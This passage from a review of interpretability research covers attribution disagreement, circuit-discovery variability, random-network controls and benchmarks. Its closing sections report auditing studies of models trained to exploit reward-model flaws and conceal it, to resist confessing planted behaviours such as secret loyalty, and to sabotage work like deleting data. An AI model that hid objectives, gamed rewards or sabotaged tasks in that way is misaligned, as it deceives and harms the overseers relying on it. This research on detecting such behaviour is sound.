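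Compensation also occurs in other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that deleting one attention layer made another compensate during factual recall. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text and found that other components partly compensated for many of the heads in later layers.

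Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components do not switch on when another fails. In their account, a component that seems to be a backup already opposes the deleted one in normal operation, and deletion removes the signal it was opposing. They write its contribution to the right answer as

contribution = own effect + coupling × dose

The dose is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the other component's signal is deleted, and −1 when that signal favours the opposite answer. Suppose the component's own effect is 1 and its coupling to the signal is −3. It contributes −2 in a normal run and +1 after the deletion, so it appears to compensate for the lost signal. At a dose of 0.5 it contributes −0.5, which is on the straight line through those two points. The contribution of a true switch would stay near −2 until the signal fell below some level, and then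 rise.

The researchers tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Of 81 neurons and other directions that the main signal could reach, 68 had a reliable coupling, and 52 of those couplings were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). They had selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of negative couplings may differ elsewhere. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven had negative couplings.

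The equation also shows why the method of deletion matters. Setting an activation to zero, replacing it with its average or replacing it with its value from another prompt can each produce a different dose, and so a different apparent effect. Deleting one component at a time would give misleading results for both Gong and colleagues' dormant backups and Ahmad and colleagues' opposing components, even though the two behave differently in a normal run.

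#### "Or" connections in circuits

Most automated circuit searches replace activations in a normal run with corrupted ones. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that this method finds connections that combine by "and" or "plus" but misses some or all of those that combine by "or". Starting from the corrupted run and restoring connections instead misses some or all of the "and" connections. They therefore ran both searches on GPT-2 small and compared the results. Connections found only by restoration were probably "or" connections, those found only by the usual search were probably "and", and those found by both were probably "plus".

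On IOI, the "or" connections into a component came almost entirely from heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, while the "and" connections typically came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that "or" connections are alternative routes for the same information.

A circuit needs only one connection from each "or" group to be faithful, so repeated searches can keep different ones. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 IOI circuits of about 5,000 connections with different random seeds, using a method that learns which connections to keep. Pairs of circuits from the usual search differed by about 510 more connections than pairs from the combined search. Searches that miss alternative connections may therefore explain some of the interchangeable circuits other researchers have found. The combined circuits were no more faithful than the usual ones, but the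 extra routes could not have raised a score that measures only whether a circuit works on its own. Chen and colleagues regard their contribution as mostly theoretical.

### Feature attribution methods on the same input

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared mainly about which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down, so the researchers based their measures of agreement on these. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position on both lists. If one method ranks three words A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is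 0.

The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. Their text model was an LSTM, an older type of network than the transformer, trained to sort news sentences by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so typically no more than one of the 11 words was in the same position. Feature agreement, which counts shared words regardless of position, was higher, at 0.61 between the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. Two random selections would share about a quarter of their words.

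Some of the disagreement came from differences in what the methods compute. On tables of personal data, such as criminal records, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the other two also factor in the feature's value.

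Krishna and colleagues then showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

#### Results on transformers

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six attribution methods on data with no pattern to learn. They fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, and the models performed at chance. They then recorded which token each method scored highest. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the results varied across training runs by more than random noise could explain. On ModernBERT, with sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients spread its top scores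 more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

A model trained on random labels may still have learned to depend on position in some arbitrary way, so a method that favours the first token could in principle be accurate. Kamp and colleagues argue that if these preferences came only from the model, all the methods would show the same ones. They also found that the method that differed most from the others was the most biased. That is a reason to check an outlier, but relying on a majority vote would be unsafe, since several methods may agree only because they share a design.

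*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared three methods on 60 mistakes that language models made in instruction following, coding, mathematics and agent tasks, and tested whether altering the highest-scoring tokens would correct each mistake. This worked every time for two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer, but sometimes failed for the plain gradient. The two successful methods are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, but correcting the mistakes is a more direct test.

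#### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the reported disagreement is not evidence about the model. They consider two attributions comparable only if they share a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, and a way of perturbing the input, and if they explain the same output. In the apple sentence, for example, one method might explain the logit of "Mary" and another the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". A word that raises both names' logits equally would count in the first explanation but not in the second.

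Changing only the baseline can produce a disagreement. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs rise together. The sensitivity to each input equals the current value of the other, which averages ½ along the path, so each input gets a score of ½. From a baseline of (1, 0), only the second input changes, so the scores are (0, 1). The first calculation explains the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), while the second explains the effect of the second input when the first is already 1.

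This is a good reason not to treat every disagreement as a fault in one of the methods, but the principle is too strong if taken literally. Deletion and Shapley values perturb the input differently, but whether they disagree depends on the model. In the table above, they agree on "A plus B" and "A only" but disagree on "A or B" and "A and B". Someone who knows what each method computes can use that pattern to detect redundancy. Methods that share every choice may compute the same quantity, in which case any disagreement is approximation error. Agreement alone proves little, because the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients even when they give identical scores.

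### A model's stated method and its internal computation

Disagreement between different kinds of method is harder to dismiss as a difference in baselines. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

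The researchers also built an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features influence each other and the output on one prompt. It showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The graph showed no sign of the carrying procedure the model had described, so the model's written answer, though a correct explanation of how to add the numbers, is a poor guide to how the model added them.

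The researchers discuss the graph's limits at length. It describes a replacement model, in which sparse features replace the MLP layers, and this model may compute the same output differently from the original. Error terms make up for whatever the features miss. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended where it did. Each graph covers a single prompt, and the researchers report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They tested many of their conclusions by altering features in the original model, so the graphs have support that the model's own account lacks.

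The addition case is one example from one model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on ten datasets, asking them to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. For a pair of cameras listed as "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750", a model would have to give its decision, score the importance of each word or field, and propose an edit that would reverse the decision. These explanations were only weakly faithful and often unstable when the prompting strategy changed, and the importance scores often did not fit the proposed edits. When asked how they had arrived at the scores, the models gave answers that were largely inconsistent with one another.

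Methods that alter the records and observe the model's decisions were much more reliable than the models' own explanations, but they require many calls to the model. This may be partly because the researchers measured the faithfulness of importance scores by removing features, which resembles what these methods do. The models' own explanations were still useful for choosing which alterations to try. A hybrid method that used them this way matched the quality of the slower methods with as little as a tenth of the computation.

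### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding the layer that stores a fact helps to change that fact in a model. They located facts by causal tracing, which is a restoration test. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

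The editing experiments mainly used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ROME edits layer 6 by default because causal tracing had pointed to early layers on average. If a fact's location matters for editing, these edits should work best on facts that tracing locates around layer 6.

Tracing results did not predict editing success. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the two was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

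ROME's near-perfect success rate might have hidden a relationship between tracing results and editing success. It scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so success hardly varied between facts. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that tracing uses.

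Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override information from others. Causal tracing may still correctly show where the model carries a fact, but where best to edit is a separate question, so an edit's success or failure does not show whether the tracing result is correct.

Later work has supported this warning while showing that some kinds of localisation do help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) identified the components that look up a fact, rather than those that merely have a large effect on the output. Edits restricted to the lookup components held up better when the prompt format changed and were harder to undo with further training. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that optimised edits at random locations could work as well as changing the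 whole model. A successful edit at the location a method suggests is therefore weak evidence for that location unless edits elsewhere do worse.

### One task analysed 15,840 ways

Researchers who use a single kind of method still have to choose its settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices affect the conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts, using the same circuit-discovery software on the same model, would write compatible descriptions.

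The model was GPT-2 small and the task was IOI. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the quantity the search tries to preserve
- how it overwrites activations
- how it corrupts the prompts
- the metric for judging a circuit
- the threshold for choosing its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis. One search objective crashed on every attempt because of a software error, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold and so yielded a claim.

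A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers the circuit mainly used and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. With only nine different statements, this rate could not exceed about 89%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, for 28.5%. Mahale had decided in advance that, even under the most lenient standard, a claim would be stable enough to file only if at least 80% of the analyses agreed.

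A regulator could fix one of the choices, but that might not make analyses agree. The table shows how often two analyses still disagree when they share a choice.

| Analyses compared | Different claims |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same way of overwriting activations | 70.1% |
| Same search objective | 70.2% |
| Same threshold | 70.7% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
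| Same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

Of the seven choices, the metric matters most. The four metrics included comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed, and sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As the "A or B" example shows, their results can differ for the same component. Comprehensiveness rejected only 13 of 3,960 analyses, while sufficiency rejected 3,083, so about half of the analyses that produced a claim used comprehensiveness.

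Circuit size matters even more, but it results from the analyst's other choices and is not set directly. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim. The counts imply that this was the "early layers" claim and that most of the circuits supporting it were this large. The contradiction between early and late layers is therefore largely between large and small circuits. Even when size is held constant, though, more than a quarter of pairs still point to different layers.

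Random circuits are a useful comparison only at equal size. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the claims from random circuits were more stable than those from discovered ones, with 67.7% of pairs differing. This happened because large random circuits touch every component in the model, so they all produce the same claim. With size held constant, discovered circuits disagreed 27.5% of the time and random ones 42.3%. Circuit discovery therefore finds more than chance would, but its results still vary too much to meet Mahale's standard.

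#### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Bayat Makou and colleagues had found that different circuits can do the same work, so the conflicting claims might describe equivalent circuits. The median pair of Mahale's circuits shared only 4% of their connections. To see whether the circuits still behaved alike, Mahale checked which prompts each one answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, almost exactly what one would expect from their accuracy alone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

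This answers the objection for the circuits the software found, but it does not show that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for the task. Accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. About a third of the analyses produced circuits of just ten connections, and circuits that get half the prompts wrong may be too incomplete to do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their shared mechanism by studying connections that together recovered most of the performance. Mahale's result concerns how reliable the reports would be, so an incomplete circuit still matters if a defensible analysis would have produced it.

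The study covers one small model and one task. Larger models have more components, which could make claims either more or less stable. The options also came from a single software library, so they omit some defensible methods. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not yet run the repeat.

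## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 small completes the apple sentence, so when Mahale's analyses of IOI disagree, researchers can't check which is right. Analyses that agree could also share the same error. To find out how often a method is right, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can analyse a network that has learned nothing, a network built to follow a known algorithm, or a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

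### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that still produces an explanation when the system contains no relevant mechanism.

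In the simplest example, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random parameters and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the chance correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about its input. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations even if the network has never learned the words' meanings, and a probe can learn to tell those activations apart.

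Researchers usually compare a probe with random guessing. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing it with probes on many randomised copies of the same network:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. They tried this on three probing tasks.

| Property | Model | Result for the trained model |
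|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the random copies |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random copies |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | The final layers clearly beat the random copies |

For the third task, only the layers above the trained word vectors were randomised. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. Much of what looked like a map of the world was therefore already in the word vectors before the model did any computation, although training did add to it.

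A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because the test measures only what the trained layers add. BERT's early layers, for example, carry plenty of information about parts of speech, but most of it comes from the words themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the test a low bar, since a result that depends on training can still have several incompatible explanations.

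SAEs have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. The researchers then marked tokens in passages of text, and the language model judged from the label alone whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained model. The gap was wider in small models. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control where every word got a new random vector each time it appeared, so that no feature could consistently respond to a word.

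Most features in the random copies responded to one token or a few at every depth, while features in the trained models' later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A label such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate and score well but show only that the network received the word. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routine comparisons with random networks, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

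#### Two standard methods under control conditions

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog", but report that two standard methods failed once they added controls. One inferred relations between words from attention patterns. They shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, but the resulting diagrams still looked linguistically structured. By the middle layers, the vector at each position was also far from the original word's vector, so a line between two positions in a diagram may not represent a relation between the two words.

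The other method uses a word's vector to predict properties that people associate with the word. On one dataset, predictions from BERT's vectors scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 when the researchers assigned the properties to words at random. The paper overstates the similarity by describing these scores as nearly the same. Its stronger evidence is that sparse data limits how high the score can go. Predicting the property table from itself, which should be trivial, scored only 0.27 with the real properties and 0.13 with the randomly assigned ones. The method therefore achieved most of the possible score even when the properties were random.

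In another control, they replaced each word's category with a random one, so that a dog might be listed as a vegetable. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They left the other properties intact, so a large drop was unlikely if categories make up a small share of the data. But someone who saw only the score of 0.23 would have no reason to suspect that the categories were random.

### Networks with a known mechanism

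Random networks can reveal false positives, but they can't show whether a method finds a mechanism that exists. To test that, researchers can compile a program into a transformer's weights, or train a network until its components carry out chosen steps. MIB includes a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified, so they could check whether each method ranked the circuit's connections above the rest.

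The rest of the benchmark uses ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, starting from 0.1% of the model's connections, and plot the results as a curve. They then compute two scores:

- Circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, and means that circuits of every size behave like the full model.
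- Circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that favour the right answer even more strongly than the full model does.

The table compares some of the methods. In the first column of results, higher is better. The others show CMD, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
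|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | **0.02** | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | **0.09** | **0.18** |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | **0.81** | 0.03 | **0.01** | 0.13 | 0.37 |

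No method leads on every task. Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG with a varying input best overall, but it doesn't come first in any of these columns.

Patching every connection measures effects directly instead of estimating them, and it did best on GPT-2 small. Surprisingly, it was worse than chance at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, which can miss their joint effects. By contrast, EAP with average activations was second best at finding the known circuit, but its circuits for GPT-2 small matched the model's behaviour much less closely than those of the other methods. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections, although a single purpose-built network is weak evidence of how often the two measures disagree.

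A competition on the same benchmark produced new methods but no overall winner. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of four methods gave the best CPR for IOI on GPT-2 small, at 2.43. Another entry discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples, and achieved some of the lowest distances. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its distance was 0.45, five times that of plain EAP. The paper concludes that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

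#### Finding one step of an algorithm

MIB also tests whether methods can locate a single step of a proposed algorithm inside a model, such as working out the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. It scores them by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps between inputs that have the effect the algorithm predicts. In Gemma-2, distributed alignment search averaged 77% across layers, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 51% for selected SAE features. It also did best on most other tasks, while SAE features were generally no better than neurons.

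Addition was an exception. The methods had to find a proposed step, carrying the one. All of them performed at about chance on Gemma-2, and distributed alignment search reached only 54% on Llama-3.1. Because this part of the benchmark tests a hypothesis about the model, the low scores could mean either that the methods missed the step or that the models don't carry at all, as the attribution graph suggested for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

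High scores can be ambiguous too. In the competition, one team added non-linear maps to distributed alignment search, which raised accuracy on Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% on questions about which country a city is in. But Sutter and colleagues had used flexible maps to match algorithms to untrained networks, so Arad and colleagues want further checks that the map has found a variable the model uses.

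#### Changing a feature and reading the output

Another test needs no knowledge of the model's circuits. If a feature represents coffee, increasing it should make the model write about coffee. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tried this with ten simple topics, including chess, snow and San Francisco. It used four models and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished".

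The researchers compared SAEs, probes, steering vectors, ordinary prompting and two "lenses". The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an intermediate layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction. The researchers worked out how to run both lenses in reverse, so that they could increase a token's score and convert the result back into an activation.

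The lenses, especially the logit lens, were generally the best at making the model mention the topic. Bhalla and colleagues think that probes and steering vectors had picked up accidental correlations, and that many SAE labels were wrong. The topics may also have suited the lenses, since each was a word or short phrase and the features of a lens are tokens. All the methods were inconsistent across features and models and often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Prompting doesn't explain the model's internals, but it is a fair benchmark for anyone who justifies an interpretation method by the control it provides.

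### Published explanations as an answer key

Networks with known circuits are rare, so researchers who build automated interpreters often grade them against published human explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one with Claude Opus 4.1. The system received the components of a circuit and investigated each one using patching, attention patterns and the logit lens, making an average of 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then tried to match the system's descriptions to the published ones for six circuits, including two for indirect object identification (IOI).

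The system did fairly well, but so did a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this kind of grading.

**The published answer may be wrong.** Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent didn't consistently find this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A grader that relied on the published label would have marked the agent down for an accurate finding.

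**The grading doesn't account for how the system reached its answer.** The agent got no credit for writing new prompts to test its hypotheses, which the one-shot version couldn't do. For example, the agent replaced the people in IOI sentences with companies.

**The model may already have learned the answer.** When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. This was easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and made mistakes. For another circuit, Claude could guess much of the published algorithm from the task alone.

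The researchers mixed Claude's experimental results with shuffled ones to see whether it was using the evidence. Accuracy fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain Claude's performance. Below 70%, accuracy barely changed. Claude may have been relying on memory in that range, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise.

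Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. A grouping scores well if heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On IOI in GPT-2 small, where scores can range from −1 to 1, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. In four of the five tasks tested, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones. The check covers only the grouping, so an interpreter could sort every head correctly and still misdescribe what each group does.

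### A model with a hidden objective

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know the right answer, and no earlier paper contains it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used this approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) to test whether auditors could discover a model's undisclosed objective.

Their model's objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training by imitating human ratings. They first trained the chatbot on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the chatbot to exploit 47 of the flaws and to avoid revealing this.

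This alone would not prove that the model had a general objective, since it might have learned 47 separate habits. The researchers therefore checked the five flaws they had held back. The model exploited these more often too, and it exploited new flaws it read about in a prompt. It seemed to have learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three could examine the model itself and its training data, as a developer could before a release, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not identify the objective.

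Each successful team relied on finding the few training documents that described the flaws. The fastest team used an SAE to look for features that were highly active on the suspicious data. Other successful techniques included searching the data and using adversarial prompts to extract information from the model. In a follow-up, Marks and colleagues found that a simpler text search based on embeddings could have replicated the fastest team's solution, although some other uses of the SAE outperformed that search. Because the game had only four teams, which differed in size and background, it is better evidence of the value of access to the data than of which method is best.

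Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Researchers have also used the hidden objective to test newer tools, such as natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into words.

### Comparing auditing tools on 56 models

A fairer comparison of tools needs more than one model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

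The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each test it had at most one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
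| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The three best tools therefore used only the model's outputs. Tools that use activations helped somewhat on one group of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group.

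A tool's average score can hide how well it detects particular behaviors. Petri's summaries made the agent slightly worse overall, but they raised the number of audits in which it identified excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64. For a planted concern with animal welfare, they reduced its successes from 60 to 37. An auditor who chose the tool with the higher average would miss much of the deference.

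Some tools also produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found that agents sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Testing a tool on its own can therefore overestimate how much the tool will help an audit. The low scores for SAEs partly reflect what this agent could do with them, and a stronger agent or a human expert might do better.

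### How planted behaviour differs from emergent behaviour

How researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% of audits of those given the stronger training. The overall average of 58% implies a rate of only about 31% for models trained on conversations. The behaviours were the same, so ranking tools only on models trained on documents would mislead readers about how the tools perform elsewhere.

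Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the training data, because a small set of documents spelled out the flaws. Behaviour that develops from many scattered influences would leave no such documents to find. In other ways, planted behaviour may be unrealistically hard to find. Before they were trained not to confess, the AuditBench models often admitted their behaviour when asked. A model that develops a flaw by accident may have no tendency to hide it, so a direct question could be enough to reveal it.

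A behaviour that appears only in certain settings can also escape notice, even if the model wasn't trained to conceal it. For a 2026 auditing game, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. The models did this when Anthropic's staff used them, but generally not otherwise.

The hidden-objective model's behaviour resembles emergent behaviour in one respect, since the model exploited flaws that nobody had trained it to exploit. But it had learned about those flaws from documents. The emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o is a harder case, because the fine-tuning data contained only insecure code. An auditor who searched that data could find the security holes and still have no reason to expect violent advice.

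## Studies that follow a behaviour as it emerges in training

An explanation of one checkpoint does not show which parts of the model's behaviour are new. Studying the model task by task may not help either. A researcher could accurately explain how the fine-tuned GPT-4o writes code and, separately, how it answers medical questions, without noticing that the same training changed both.

### Why one checkpoint cannot show what changed

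Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented medical assistant. The original model tells 85% of users who describe an emergency to get immediate help, and fine-tuning on medical facts raises this to 90%. The developers then prompt the model to reason step by step, and the rate falls to 20%. Someone who applied feature attribution only to the final version might find that words such as "mild" and "wait" scored highly when the model discouraged urgent care. But the same words might have scored just as highly in the version that gave good advice. Nor could they tell from the final version alone that the drop followed the new prompt rather than the fine-tuning.

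The same researchers ran a real experiment on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model recommended urgent care on 29% of 93 prompts that described urgent situations. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered this rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while fine-tuning on correct advice made no significant difference.

For one prompt, Integrated Gradients gave "headache" the highest score in the fine-tuned model, but the score for "mild" had increased most relative to the original model. This held across three fine-tuning runs. An SAE gave a similar result. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had become less active. None of those eight was among the 20 most active features in the fine-tuned model, so anyone who looked only at that model would have missed them.

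The feature labels are less convincing than the patching results. Fine-tuning apparently suppressed a feature for acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures and strengthened one for poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury, but these sound like nearly the same topic. In the patching experiments, copying activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points at the layer where the two models differed most, and had no significant effect at an early layer.

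### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

Researchers have to establish when a change happened before they can explain it, and the answer can depend on the metric. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps Wei and colleagues had reported came from the scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth improvement when they replotted the results with continuous metrics, but accepted that some jumps could be real.

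For example, if an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, the chance of an exact match is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 (largest) | 99% | 90.4% |

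Accuracy per token rises by nine or ten points at every step, but exact match stays below 3% for the first three models and then climbs to 90%. A researcher who saw only the exact-match scores might look for a circuit that appears in the fifth model, although the results can be explained without one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a simpler case in which a test counts an answer as a success only when a hidden score passes a threshold. The result can then jump from 0 to 1 while the score rises smoothly.

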